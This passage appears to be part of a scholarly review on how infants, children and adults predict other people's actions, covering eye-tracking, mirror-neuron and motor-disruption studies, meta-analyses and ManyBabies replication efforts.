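A hand's movement can reveal where the hand is going. People lift a hand higher and move it faster when reaching for a distant object than for a near one, and observers who match the movement to their own motor plans should be able to tell which object the person is reaching for. Earlier experiments with infants had mixed results. In one, 13-month-olds looked ahead to a rod only if the hand's orientation matched it, but Melzel and colleagues point out that the infants saw the same grasp six times and could have learned where it ended.

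In one experiment, 98 children and adults watched a hand reach over a wooden block, disappear behind a screen, then come out and grasp one of two identical cubes, one nearer than the other. When the hand was going to the near cube, all age groups looked there first. When it was going to the far cube, three-year-olds' first look at a cube was correct only 15% of the time, compared with 23% for four-year-olds, 30% for ten-year-olds and 61% for adults. Even the adults' first looks were not reliably better than chance, though adults spent more time looking at the far cube overall.

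Another 80 people saw the same films, but the experimenter stopped each one while the hand was hidden and asked which cube it would grasp. Ten-year-olds were right 92% of the time and adults 96%, while the younger children were guessing. Ten-year-olds could evidently use the movement to predict the goal when asked, even though their eyes went to the near cube. Melzel and colleagues argue that children's gaze follows the direction of a movement to the first object in its path. This strategy is sensible because the near cube is on the way to the far one.

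Three-year-olds have been reaching for things for years, so these results count against the idea that motor resonance automatically guides their gaze. They also fit poorly with the rationality principle, since a high, fast reach is a wasteful way to get the near cube. However, the hand paused behind the screen for a second and a half, which people don't normally do when reaching. The pause may have disrupted a process that works only in real time.

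### Pupil size and wasted effort

Predictive gaze usually shows where an observer expects an action to end, but not what route she expects it to take. The woman in the doorway could look at the fridge early whether she expected the man to walk round the chair or climb over it. Changes in pupil size can provide some evidence about the expected route. Pupils widen when people pay closer attention or have more to process, and an eye tracker can record this during a single event, so researchers don't have to habituate the infant first.

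Gredebäck and Melinder (2011), in *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, showed twelve infants films of one adult feeding another a piece of banana. The feeder used a spoon to put it on the back of the other woman's hand, and she ate it from there. In one film a barrier blocked the way to her mouth, so the feeder could reach only her hand. In another the barrier stood out of the way, which made the detour pointless. The infants' pupils widened more when the detour was pointless (p = 0.03). Brightness probably doesn't explain this, because the barrier's shadow darkened the spoon's path when the detour was necessary, which should have made pupils wider in that film.

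Only two of the infants had ever eaten from a spoon, so few could have been drawing on their own experience of being fed, though most had often watched other people eat. The result is also hard to reconcile with the condition without a barrier, in which the infants' pupils responded about equally whether the spoon went to the hand or straight to the mouth. By the rationality principle, a barrier that blocks nothing should make no difference. Gredebäck and Melinder suggest that the barrier may have helped infants notice what the feeder could and couldn't do, or that without it they took the hand to be the goal. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, six-month-olds reacted to the detour even without a barrier.

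### Misjudging where a hand vanished

Experiments with adults can measure the expected path more directly. When a moving object vanishes, people tend to report that it got further along its expected path than it did, an error called representational momentum. In *Perceptual teleology*, Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018) used this error to find out what path people expect a hand to take.

The 85 participants watched films of a hand reaching for something such as an apple or a stapler, either in a straight line or in an arc. The researchers edited the films to show each movement both with and without an obstacle in the way. The hand vanished partway, and participants touched the screen where they had last seen the tip of its index finger. For straight reaches, they touched 5.7 pixels higher when there was an obstacle than when there wasn't. For arched reaches, they touched 8.7 pixels lower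 when there was no obstacle than when there was one. The hand had vanished at the same points in each comparison, so both errors were in the direction of the efficient path. Both were small, at less than 1% of the screen's height.

The effect appeared even when participants were not told to think about the obstacle. It was larger when they had to say beforehand whether there was one, and it seemed larger still when they had to say whether the hand should go "straight" or "over". In *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, McDonough and Bach (2023) repeated the experiment online with 133 people who responded with a mouse. Their responses again shifted toward the efficient path, by 2.5 pixels for straight reaches and 4.9 pixels for arched ones.

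Hudson and colleagues tested whether the obstacle itself attracts or repels people's responses, whatever they expect of the hand. When they replaced the hand with a motionless shape, the obstacle made no difference. *Sonic Sleight of Hand*, a study of how sounds change where people see a robot hand stop, points out that aiming a finger or a mouse also introduces errors. To avoid these, Hudson and colleagues ran a version in which participants only judged whether a marker, shown a quarter of a second after the fingertip vanished, was in the same place, and the bias remained.

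In another version, flickering visual noise just after the hand vanished cut the bias to about a third of its size. Such noise interferes with early visual processing, so the researchers argue that the expectation affects what people see, or how the visual system fills in the path just after the hand disappears. They think it unlikely that participants adjusted their answers to please the experimenter, because nobody in a pilot test guessed the purpose.

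### Efficient paths, familiar paths and the hand's own movement

The bias depends on how the object moves. In *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, some participants saw a ball in place of the hand. They still misplaced it toward the efficient path when it sped up and slowed down like a reaching hand, but the bias almost disappeared when it moved in a straight line at constant speed. So adults do not expect every object moving toward an obstacle to avoid it. The second ball lacked both the changing speed and the curved path of a hand, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them matters.

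A motor account could explain this if only hand-like movement activates the observer's own reaching system. The researchers consider that possible but favour an explanation within vision. In their earlier experiment, moving their own hand forwards or backwards did not bias where people saw someone else's hand vanish, but knowing the other person's goal did. *Differential temporal dynamics in motor imagery* (2026) raises a related difficulty for simple versions of simulation. People who imagined how an action would continue made different timing errors for long robotic actions than for human ones, as if they had slowed their imagined movement for the robot. If they were using their own motor system to imagine the action, they must have been adjusting it to the actor.

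Learned regularities are harder to rule out as an explanation. People usually reach efficiently, and McDonough and Bach acknowledge that the visual system may have picked up this pattern from experience without attributing any intention to the hand. An experiment by McDonough, Costantini and colleagues (2020) is consistent with this. Observers misjudged the position of a reaching hand, shifting it toward whichever object suited its grip, such as a small object for a pinch. This bias did not depend on what they said the person was reaching for.

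What observers know about a person's goal can also shift where they see the hand. McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues (2025), in *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals into expectations*, had people listen to a man say something like "I'm really hungry!" before he reached toward a donut and a hammer. After his hand vanished, they judged it to have been closer to the donut than it was, most reliably when the reach was heading between the two objects. The bias did not appear when he said that he was *not* hungry. Participants still had to pick out the donut as the thing he didn't want, so attending to an object was not enough to produce the bias.

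This experiment tested the effect of goals but not of efficiency, because neither object required a detour. To separate the effect of efficiency from that of familiarity, researchers would need an action whose most efficient path observers have never seen. The impossible arm movement that Southgate, Johnson and Csibra showed to infants would be a good candidate.

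## Motor activity in the observer's brain

Eye movements and misplaced hands show what observers expect, but not whether they use their own motor system to form the expectation. Researchers can look for motor activity more directly by recording from the brain or muscles of someone who is only watching. They usually find some, but they disagree about what it does. A recording alone cannot show that the activity helps observers predict, so researchers have to disrupt it and find that the predictions get worse. They would also have to find that people who cannot produce the activity cannot predict before concluding that observers need it.

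### Mirror neurons and simulation theory

In the early 1990s, neuroscientists recording from single cells in macaque monkeys found some that fired both when the monkey grasped a piece of food and when it watched an experimenter grasp one. These mirror neurons lie in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, and in part of the parietal cortex. Their firing corresponds to whole acts, such as grasping or tearing, rather than to the contraction of particular muscles. Seeing the food alone does not make them fire.

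Researchers can seldom record from single cells in people, so the human evidence is less direct. In 1995 Fadiga and colleagues stimulated people's motor cortex with magnetic pulses, making their muscles twitch. The twitches were larger while people watched someone grasp an object, but only in the muscles they would have used to grasp it themselves.

Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese were the first to connect mirror neurons with simulation theory, in 1998, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people predict others by simulating them, an observer should go through states that resemble the other person's, which theory-theory gives no reason to expect. Mirror neurons put the watching monkey's motor system into something like the state it would be in if the monkey were acting, so Gallese and Goldman took them as support for simulation theory. They suggested that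 the cells might be a forerunner of the human ability to work out what others want. But the resemblance doesn't show what causes the motor activity, or whether the observer learns anything from it.

### Whether the movement or the goal comes first

Suppose the man in the kitchen lifts his arm toward the fridge door. On one account, which Giacomo Rizzolatti, Gallese and others call direct matching, the woman in the doorway understands what he is doing through motor resonance. Her motor system copies his movement before her brain has interpreted it, and since she opens the fridge with the same movement, she recognizes that his goal is to open it.

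In *Action mirroring and action understanding*, Csibra (2007) argues instead that the woman first works out the man's goal without her motor system, perhaps by noticing that his path makes sense only as a way to the fridge. Her motor system then generates the movements that would achieve this goal, and she uses these to predict what his arm is about to do. Csibra calls this action reconstruction. It lets her notice early if she has guessed the wrong goal and time her own movements to his, for example when he is handing her a bottle. When she has no idea of the goal, her motor system can work from a cruder description of the movement.

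Csibra's observer is still simulating, since she reuses the system that controls her own actions. But she finds the man's goal in some other way and uses the simulation to predict how he will reach it. Gallese and Goldman's original proposal, in which the observer tries out candidate goals, was closer to Csibra's account than to direct matching. Csibra notes that direct matching later replaced their idea.

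Csibra also argues that two claims of direct matching are in tension, namely that an observer's motor activity copies the observed movement and that this copying reveals the goal. The more closely the activity copies the details of a movement, the less it reveals about the goal. And if the activity changes with the goal while the movement stays the same, the observer cannot have found the goal by copying the movement.

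### Recordings from monkeys

Many mirror neurons respond to observed actions that don't exactly match the monkey's own. Depending on the study, between 19% and 41% fire only when the two actions match down to the type of grip. About 60% need a less exact match. A cell that fires when the monkey grasps with its hand may also fire when the monkey sees someone grasp with the mouth. In one early study, 38% of the cells responded to an observed action that the monkey's own action could logically follow. Such a cell might fire when the monkey saw food placed on a table, and again when the monkey picked food up.

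Mirror neuron activity also depends on what the monkey knows about the situation. Umiltà and colleagues let monkeys watch a hand reach behind a screen. Some mirror neurons fired if the monkey knew there was food behind the screen, but not if it knew there was none, although the visible movement was the same. In an experiment by Fogassi and colleagues, some cells were more active when the monkey grasped something to eat it, and others when it grasped something to put it in a container. These cells showed the same difference when the monkey watched an experimenter do the grasping. The monkey could tell which action would follow by the type of object and whether there was a container on the table.

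The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod suggested to Csibra that people may grasp slightly differently when they are about to eat, and that the cells could have responded to this difference. Csibra replies that, if so, the cells were copying details of movement, and the experiment gives no evidence about whether monkeys understand intentions.

For two months, Ferrari and colleagues had monkeys watch people pick up food with sticks. The monkeys never learned to do it, and one did not even try to use a stick to get food outside its cage. Yet some of the cells that fired when the monkeys grasped food by hand began to fire when they saw a person pick it up with a stick, a different movement with the same result.

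In an earlier paper, *Mirror neurons and action understanding. Is simulation involved?*, Csibra concluded that mirror neurons reflect the end of the process of interpreting an action, not its beginning. The monkey data support him against the strict version of direct matching, in which the motor system copies a movement without any prior interpretation. The data are less of a problem for the view that the motor system learns which sights go with which outcomes. Because the data are all recordings, they cannot show that a monkey uses the activity, either to find the goal or to predict the movement.

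### Infants' motor activity before an action

With infants, researchers record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When the body is at rest, electrodes over the sensorimotor cortex pick up a regular wave called the mu rhythm. Its frequency is about 6 to 9 cycles a second in infants and 8 to 13 in adults, according to *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds*. The wave weakens when people move and when they watch others move. Researchers call this mu suppression and treat it as a sign of motor activity in the brain.

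In *Predictive motor activation during action observation in human infants* (2009), Southgate, Johnson and colleagues used the mu rhythm to find out when the motor activity starts. Fifteen nine-month-olds sat in front of a puppet stage. Curtains opened on a toy, and about a second later a hand came in from the right and took it away. The researchers also had each infant reach for toys, to find the frequency that weakened when that infant moved. During the show, the infants' mu rhythm weakened before the hand appeared (p = 0.02 over the left side of the brain). This early weakening was absent in the first three trials and appeared in the next three, by which time the infants could have learned what was coming.

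Infants cannot match a movement they have not yet seen, so motor activity that precedes the movement is not simply a reaction to seeing it. A defender of direct matching could still argue that the opening curtains reminded the infants of the hand, and that this memory reactivated a motor program that seeing the hand had first triggered.

A year later, the same team tested how infants respond to a reaching hand when its target is hidden. Twenty-two nine-month-olds saw a hand come in either ready to grasp or with its back turned down. For half of them, the hand disappeared behind a small screen, and for the other half it came to rest on the bare stage. The mu rhythm weakened only when a grasping hand went behind the screen. Grasping is more familiar than touching something with the back of the hand, which might explain part of this result, but not why the same grasping hand failed to produce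 motor activity when infants could see that there was nothing to grasp. The infants seem to have concluded that the hand was reaching for something before their motor system became active.

*Motor Activation During the Prediction of Nonexecutable Actions in Infants* (Southgate and Begus, 2013) reports a third experiment, which used actions that infants cannot perform. Thirty-three nine-month-olds saw two objects, one of which always moved while the other stayed still. A hand moved the object in one group, a mechanical claw moved it in another, and it slid by itself in the third. The infants then saw still pictures of one object at a time. Their mu rhythm weakened when they saw the object that was about to move (p = 0.001) but not the other one (p = 0.44). There was no detectable difference between the three groups.

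The experiment had 33 infants in three groups, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the hand. Still, infants have no motor program that matches an object sliding across a screen. Southgate and Begus conclude that infants' motor activity results from identifying a goal. They acknowledge that their data don't quite fit this, because the sliding object had no visible goal, and suggest that infants could expect it to start moving without considering where it would end up. Adults' motor activity can also anticipate a movement that has no goal. When people watched a hand bend up and down at the wrist in a steady rhythm, their own wrist reflexes rose and fell about 160 milliseconds ahead of it. The motor system may help to predict many kinds of regular events, not just goal-directed actions.

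Infants too young to walk can also predict how someone else's legs will move. *Predictive action tracking without motor experience in 8-month-old infants* (De Klerk, Southgate and Csibra, 2016) found that infants followed stepping movements predictively when the film was upright but not when it was upside down. In a second experiment, infants showed more sensorimotor activity when upright steps were briefly hidden than when upside-down steps were. The researchers think that infants may base such predictions on having often watched other people walk, which would mean relying on regularities.

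Other experiments do find that an infant's own abilities matter. Natale, Senna and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting others' intention involves motor resonance*, recorded muscle activity in six- and nine-month-olds and concluded that motor experience affects how well infants predict the goal of an action. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link* (2025), describe experiments in which infants of 14 to 16 months showed more mu suppression for films of crawling than of walking, and the difference was larger in those who had been crawling for longer. Ten-month-olds who had learned a new action that made a sound later showed more mu suppression to that sound than to the sound of an action they had only watched. But in another experiment, nine-month-olds showed mu suppression to the sound of a toy they had only seen someone else shake.

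In one training study, babies who could not yet walk took steps on a treadmill while watching a live video of their own legs or a video of another baby's. Afterwards they showed more mu suppression when they saw other infants walk, but the increase did not depend on how many steps they had taken. Among those who had watched their own legs, the increase was larger in those who paid more attention to the video. They may have learned to link the sight of a step with the feeling of taking one.

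Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff conclude from 25 years of such work that infants do not need experience of a specific action to process it, but that experience has an effect. A few studies also connect motor activity to what infants do next. Neuroscience News' *Social Thinking in the Infant Brain* reports on 36 seven-month-olds who watched an actor reach for one of two toys and then chose a toy themselves. Their brain activity while watching predicted how they would respond. This makes it more likely that the activity is useful, but closer attention to the actor could explain both the activity and the response.

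### Brain imaging of unusual actions

Brain scanners are slower than electrodes but show more precisely which areas are active. Marcel Brass, Gergely and colleagues used one in 2007 to study how adults make sense of an odd action. The adults watched films of someone working a light switch with a knee. In some films the person's hands were full, which made the knee a sensible choice, and in others nothing justified it. Areas outside the mirror system were more active when the action made no sense, but the researchers found no such difference within the mirror system.

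The movement was much the same in both cases, so a system that only copies movements could not have distinguished them. Observers had to relate the action to the constraints, as the rationality principle requires, to see that using the knee was reasonable in one film and not in the other. They seem to have done this outside the motor system. The experiment shows only that the mirror areas were no more active when the action was puzzling, not that they were inactive. In one-year-olds the constraints do seem to affect motor activity, since *Reduced Mu Power* found that the response to an unusual action depends on the context. This would fit Csibra's proposal that an assessment of the situation comes before the motor activity.

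### Disrupting the motor system

Recordings and scans cannot show that motor activity contributes anything, so researchers have also interfered with it. The evidence on predictive gaze already suggested that stimulating adults' motor cortex makes them slower to look at the goal of someone else's action. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants' Processing of Other People's Manual Actions*, list several related findings. Magnetic stimulation of the premotor region makes adults worse at telling a whole-hand grip from a fingertip grip and disrupts their processing of new action goals. Finger tapping, unlike a memory task, impairs people's ability to look ahead when they watch someone put balls in a bucket, so being busy does not fully explain the impairment. People whose hands are tied look later at the object another person is about to grasp.

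These experiments show that the motor system helps observers predict actions, but not that they need it, because people with a disrupted motor system still predict, only more slowly or less accurately. Most of the findings also leave open whether motor activity helps the observer identify the goal or happens after she has identified it. If the motor system fills in the coming movement once she knows the goal, disrupting it should still slow her predictive eye movements. The effect on new action goals is harder for Csibra to explain, because he thinks that observers can identify goals without their motor system.

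In a 2022 review, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that the brain areas with mirror neurons contribute to low-level processing of other people's actions, such as telling types of grip apart, but not to high-level interpretation, such as working out what someone intends. On this view, the woman in the doorway might use her motor system to see how the man is about to grip the fridge handle, but not to work out why he wants to open the fridge.

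Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff taped infants' hands, because magnetic stimulation is not an option with infants. Forty-eight 12-month-olds watched a woman slide her hand toward a large and a small object, with her fingers either spread wide or pinched together. For half of the trials, tape and mittens held the infants' thumbs against their fingers so they could not form a grip. The researchers measured how much longer infants looked at the object that suited the woman's grip than at the other, before her hand turned toward either.

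On average the tape made no difference (p = 0.622). But infants with better fine motor skills, as reported by their parents, looked less at the suitable object when their hands were taped (p = 0.017), especially when the woman used the fingertip grip. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff suggest that these infants normally use a motor program for gripping, which the tape blocked. However, the infants as a group did not prefer the suitable object even when their hands were free, so they may not have been predicting the reach from the grip at all. The tape did not make them look less at the scene overall, but the experiment had no control condition with tape that left the grip free. The result is weak evidence that motor activity helps infants predict actions, and a reason to repeat the experiment with such a control.

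### People born without hands or arms

People born without hands offer the most direct test of whether observers need a matching motor program. Southgate and Begus cite a 2007 study by Gazzola and colleagues in which such people watched hand actions, and the brain areas that control their feet became active. They had no motor program for the hand movements, so they could not have been copying them, but they may have been working out how they would reach the same goal themselves. Csibra's account predicts this, but the recording does not show whether the foot-area activity helped them understand what they saw.

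In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested how well people born with absent or severely shortened arms understand arm and hand actions, compared with people who have typical arms. Despite some variation between individuals, the first group could recognise, anticipate and remember these actions as well as the second. Both groups also saw a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position, but only when the expected position was not awkward for an arm. Researchers had earlier taken this pattern as a sign that observers simulate the movement with their own bodies.

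A defender of simulation can cite Gazzola's result to argue that these people simulated a reach as a foot movement. That could explain how they understood the goal of the reach, but it poorly explains how they knew which positions are awkward for an elbow or a wrist, because a foot bends differently. They could have learned the limits of an arm from a lifetime of watching other people's. The infants who accepted an impossible, snaking reach as a sensible way to get a ball had not yet learned those limits, although they had working arms of their own.

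## Meta-analyses and replications of the infant findings

Twenty infants watched a ball jump needlessly high over a low barrier, and only twelve watched one adult feed another by a pointless detour. Samples this small are normal in infant research, so some of the findings may be noise. If many laboratories each test twenty infants, a few will find a difference in looking times by chance, and those few are the most likely to publish. The differences may also be real but unrelated to what the infants expected. An unexpected film has to look different from an expected one, and infants attend to changes in colour, brightness, shape and motion whether or not they expected anything.

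### Looking at the new and looking at the unexpected

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, examined both doubts by pooling 76 studies from 33 papers, five of them unpublished. The studies had tested 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Some concerned objects, for example whether infants expect a ball to fall when nothing holds it up. Others concerned agents, for example whether infants expect them to move efficiently. In every study the infants saw one kind of film repeatedly and then two test films, so Kunin and colleagues could calculate two effects from the same infants:

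violation effect = first look at the unexpected film − first look at the expected film

novelty effect = first look at the expected film − look at the last film before the test

The novelty effect measures infants' response to visual change alone, because the expected film always shows something new, such as a lower barrier, without violating their expectations.

On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected film than at the expected one (the violation effect), and 1.7 seconds longer at the expected film than at the last film before the test (the novelty effect). To compare studies, researchers divide such differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely looking times vary. On this scale, the violation effect was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37) and the novelty effect was 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37). The two did not differ reliably, so infants respond to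 a broken expectation about as strongly as to a visual change, which few researchers doubt they notice.

Publication bias could have inflated the violation effect. Small studies often miss the true effect in either direction, so if researchers publish mainly the high results, the small studies in the literature will be skewed upward. Kunin and colleagues found this skew for the violation effect but not for the novelty effect, which the original researchers had no reason to promote. They found no bias in either effect with a second test, which checks whether significant results are suspiciously common. Correcting for the skew reduced the violation effect to 0.17, and a correction based on the second test reduced it to 0.23. Both estimates were still reliably above zero, so noise and selective publication do not explain the whole effect.

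### How many infants a study needs

An effect of this size is hard to detect with twenty infants. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, and each infant sees both test films. The number of infants she needs is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

where d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.29 she needs 94 infants. With the corrected estimates of 0.23 and 0.17, she needs about 150 and 285.

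The studies in the pool had 25 infants on average. With an effect of d = 0.29, a study of that size has less than a one in three chance of a significant result. Any significant result would also overestimate the effect, because with 25 infants only an observed effect of about 0.41 or more is significant. Comparisons with a control group need larger samples. To show that infants respond more in the main condition than in a control condition where they don't respond at all, a researcher needs about 187 infants in each group. Liu and Spelke had twenty in each, which helps explain why excluding a single infant made their comparison with the control group non-significant.

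These figures are somewhat pessimistic. The formula assumes a correlation of 0.5 between an infant's looks at the two films, and a higher correlation would reduce the figures. Kunin and colleagues also used only the first look at each film, whereas many studies average over two or three pairs of test films, which reduces noise. Some experiments may produce much larger effects than the average. Even so, a single infant study that fails to find an effect is weak evidence against the effect, and one that finds a large effect has probably overestimated it.

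### What the critics say about long looks

The developmental psychologist Markus Paulus, who explained infants' copying of the head touch by motor resonance, is among those who doubt that long looks reveal expectations. Critics of the method argue that visual change explains the long looks more simply. They also object that infants sometimes look longer at the *expected* film, so a difference in looking time in either direction is hard to interpret.

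Kunin and colleagues respond to the second objection by noting that infants looked longer at the unexpected film in 62 of the 76 studies. The results also did not fall into two clusters, as they would if some experiments reliably produced the opposite preference. This count may be too favourable, because the researchers had to leave out several papers that reported longer looks at familiar or expected events but did not give the figures needed for the analysis.

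Their answer to the first objection is less direct. The novelty and violation effects varied with different factors, which would be unexpected if the violation effect were just another response to visual change. The novelty effect was larger in studies that repeated the first film until infants lost interest than in studies that showed it a fixed number of times, but this made no difference to the violation effect. The violation effect was larger in younger infants, while age made no difference to the novelty effect. Kunin and colleagues relied most on a comparison between individual infants. Those who lost interest faster responded more to the visual change afterwards, but not more to the broken expectation.

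Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers define the effects. An infant who has lost interest has, by definition, just given the film a short look. The novelty effect subtracts that look from the next one, but the violation effect does not use it. The comparison is still informative, because an infant who has studied the first film thoroughly ought to be quicker to notice *any* change from it, including the one in the unexpected film. But the comparison can't show what infants respond to in the unexpected film. Each experiment needs its own control condition to show that, such as the films in which the barrier was never in the agent's way.

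The pooled result is also weaker evidence about efficiency than about looking times in general, because it averages over falling balls, reaching hands and jumping agents. The 33 papers include neither the 1995 experiment with the jumping circle nor Csibra's follow-ups. Shari Liu, the last author of the analysis, is also the first author of eight of the 33 papers, including several on efficiency. The pooled evidence on prereaching infants is similarly narrow.

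In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021) repeated one of the efficiency experiments over the internet. On a laptop or tablet at home, 27 infants watched the films of the agent that jumps too high, while an experimenter observed them over a video call. The infants looked at the needlessly high jump for 19.7 seconds and at the efficient one for 14.1 (p = 0.012), a slightly larger difference than in the original experiment. Two people who could not see the films timed the looks. However, the infants were between 6 and 13 months old, with an average age of over ten months, so the result doesn't confirm that *six*-month-olds have this expectation. Chuey and colleagues also did not repeat the control conditions, and their team included Liu. The result is still useful because the effect appeared again with a different screen, room and procedure.

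### Looking ahead to a goal or along a path

Findings on predictive gaze have held up less well. In most early experiments, including the one with toys and a bucket, the goal never moved, so infants could have been following a familiar path. Cannon and Woodward (2012) separated the goal from the path by adapting the task in which two toys change places. Eleven-month-olds saw a hand grasp the same one of two toys three times. The toys then swapped positions, and the hand began to move again but stopped before turning toward either toy. The infants looked ahead to the toy the hand had grasped before, in its new place, but did not do this for a mechanical claw. Both results fit the view that infants understand human actions first, perhaps through their own experience of reaching.

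Ganglmayer, Attig, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, could not reproduce this. They began with a cartoon fish that swam behind a disc on its way to one of two objects, because infants in an earlier experiment had predicted the path of such a fish. They then changed the film step by step until it matched Cannon and Woodward's as closely as possible. The table shows where 12-month-olds looked first after the objects had changed places.

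| Film | Infants | Looks to the old place | Looks to the old goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish that passes behind a disc | 24 | 51 | 28 |
| Fish that stays in view | 24 | 47 | 37 |
| Hand, with the timing of the fish film | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| Hand, with the original timing | 32 | 83 | 36 |
| Newly filmed copy of the original | 32 | 66 | 44 |

A second laboratory tested another 34 infants with a hand and with a cartoon pig. Across all six experiments, infants looked to the old place 423 times and to the old goal 258 times. They seem to have expected the agent to repeat its movement. They also did no better with the hand than with the fish, although they should have if their own reaching helped them to predict.

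The evidence that infants follow paths is weaker than the evidence that they don't follow goals. Each infant contributed several looks to these totals. When Ganglmayer and colleagues compared infants instead of individual looks, the preference for the old location was no longer significant in the closest replication (p = 0.13), although it was significant across the six experiments combined.

The adults' results are harder to explain. In the second laboratory, 35 adults watched the same films. They looked ahead to the pig's old goal, but in the films of the hand they looked ahead to the old place, as the two-year-olds did. Adults surely understand that someone who keeps picking up a ball may want the ball. If they can still look at the wrong object, an infant's failure to look at the right one does not prove that she misunderstood the goal. Another team had found that adults do look ahead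 to the goal of a hand, so the adult result needs repeating.

Results from older children are no more consistent. Ganglmayer and colleagues describe experiments with a visible person in which 15-month-olds took longer to start looking toward the goal than toward the old location, 21-month-olds predicted the goal only on the first test, and two-year-olds showed no preference. An ability that develops steadily should not produce this pattern, so at least some of these results must be due to chance or to details of the films.

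### When two measures disagree in the same infants

Looking-time experiments show that infants expect a hand to go for the same toy as before, while many gaze experiments show that they don't. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, took both measurements from the same infants watching the same films, so that differences in films or infants couldn't explain the conflicting results. Twenty-four nine-month-olds watched a fish swim behind a disc and come out toward one of two objects. After eight repetitions, the objects changed places. While the fish was hidden, an eye tracker recorded where the infants looked for it to reappear. Once the fish had reached an object, the researchers timed how long the infants kept looking.

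The infants looked longer when the fish went to the other object, so they responded to a change of goal after they saw it. But before the fish reappeared, they did not look toward its old goal, and any preference they had was for the old path. In a second experiment with a wider range of ages, looking times and anticipatory looks still gave different results until after the third birthday, when both reflected the goal.

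Daum and colleagues point out that infants have different amounts of time and information under the two measures. An infant who watches a completed action has seen everything and can take as long as she likes to make sense of it. To look ahead, she has to recall the goal, notice where it is now, and move her eyes there before the fish comes out, so she may know what the fish is after and still be too slow. Daum and colleagues also speculate that the two measures tap different visual pathways in the brain, one that identifies objects and another that tracks locations. Under either explanation, an infant could have a goal in mind without using it to direct her eyes. Alternatively, she may attribute no goal in advance and work one out only after something odd has happened.

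Few studies have directly tested whether infants look ahead along the efficient path, rather than just react to a wasteful one. Daum and colleagues cite one in which Paulus and colleagues adapted the jumping-circle experiment and found that infants' predictions did not match their looking times. According to Ganglmayer and colleagues, a 2011 study by Paulus's team found that nine-month-olds predicted an agent's path from the paths it had chosen before. These findings suggest that infants look ahead during an action based on regularities they have seen, even if their later response depends on whether the action was efficient.

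### Predicting from what an agent knows

Some researchers have used predictive gaze to test whether children take account of beliefs as well as goals. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked ahead to the place where a person with a false belief would search for an object, which would amount to taking the intentional stance. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children aged 25 months and found no sign that they did this. However, only 54% of the children with usable data had looked to the right place in the warm-up films, where nobody had a false belief. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the children understood beliefs, because it had not reliably got them to predict actions at all. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence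 for false belief-based action prediction*, had more success getting children aged two to four to predict actions from goals, but their results for beliefs were mixed.

ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories, addressed the problem in its second project, ManyBabies 2. The team included researchers who had reported the original effects and others who had failed to replicate them. They made a new film in which a small animated character flees from a chaser through an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of the two exits. The chaser follows, and while it is inside the tunnel, the researchers record which exit the viewer looks at. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports that in a pilot study with 65 toddlers and 42 adults, 68% of toddlers' first looks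 and 69% of adults' went to the correct exit. Another 125 toddlers, who watched at home while a webcam tracked their eyes, also predicted correctly, though less consistently than toddlers in the laboratory.

In the main experiment, the character hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge condition, the chaser sees the move. In the ignorance condition, the chaser leaves before the character hides and returns after the move. Viewers who keep track of what the chaser has seen should look more at the correct exit in the knowledge condition. The researchers compared knowledge with ignorance because this distinction is simpler than false belief, and there is little point in testing false belief with a method that fails on the simpler distinction.

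*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, across 47 laboratories. It found clear evidence that adults distinguished a knowledgeable chaser from an ignorant one. The toddlers did not do so in the way the researchers had predicted. They tended to look to the other character's real hiding place in both conditions, and Zimmer adds that they did this substantially *more* when the chaser was ignorant.

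With over 500 toddlers, a small sample can no longer plausibly explain the result. The teleological stance, which proposes that toddlers predict from the goal and the actual situation, accounts for the result except for the difference between the conditions. Looking where something last happened is a simpler strategy that would fit equally well. The character always last moves beside the correct exit, so a toddler using this strategy would seem to predict the chaser's goal. The team had also warned in advance against reading too much into a negative result. They designed the films to be adapted later for false-belief tests, which made the story longer and more complicated than a test of ignorance needs to be.

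McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review the consortium's first ten years in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They count ManyBabies 2 among several projects whose results were null or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They had hoped that larger samples would solve most measurement problems. Larger samples show more reliably whether a group responds, but they don't make measurements of individual infants more consistent or reveal whether a long look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

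The best-supported infant finding is therefore that infants in the second half of their first year look longer at an action that wastes effort, provided they have seen the agent act efficiently before. Studies with several kinds of film have found this, the best of them control for visual interest, and one experiment has been replicated under new conditions. The evidence that three-month-olds have the same expectation is much weaker. Claims that infants look ahead to a goal that has moved, or that two-year-olds look ahead based on what someone believes, will remain weak until researchers can reproduce them reliably. This also weakens the case for simulation theory, because its supporters have relied on predictive gaze as evidence.

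## Experiments with apes, monkeys and other animals

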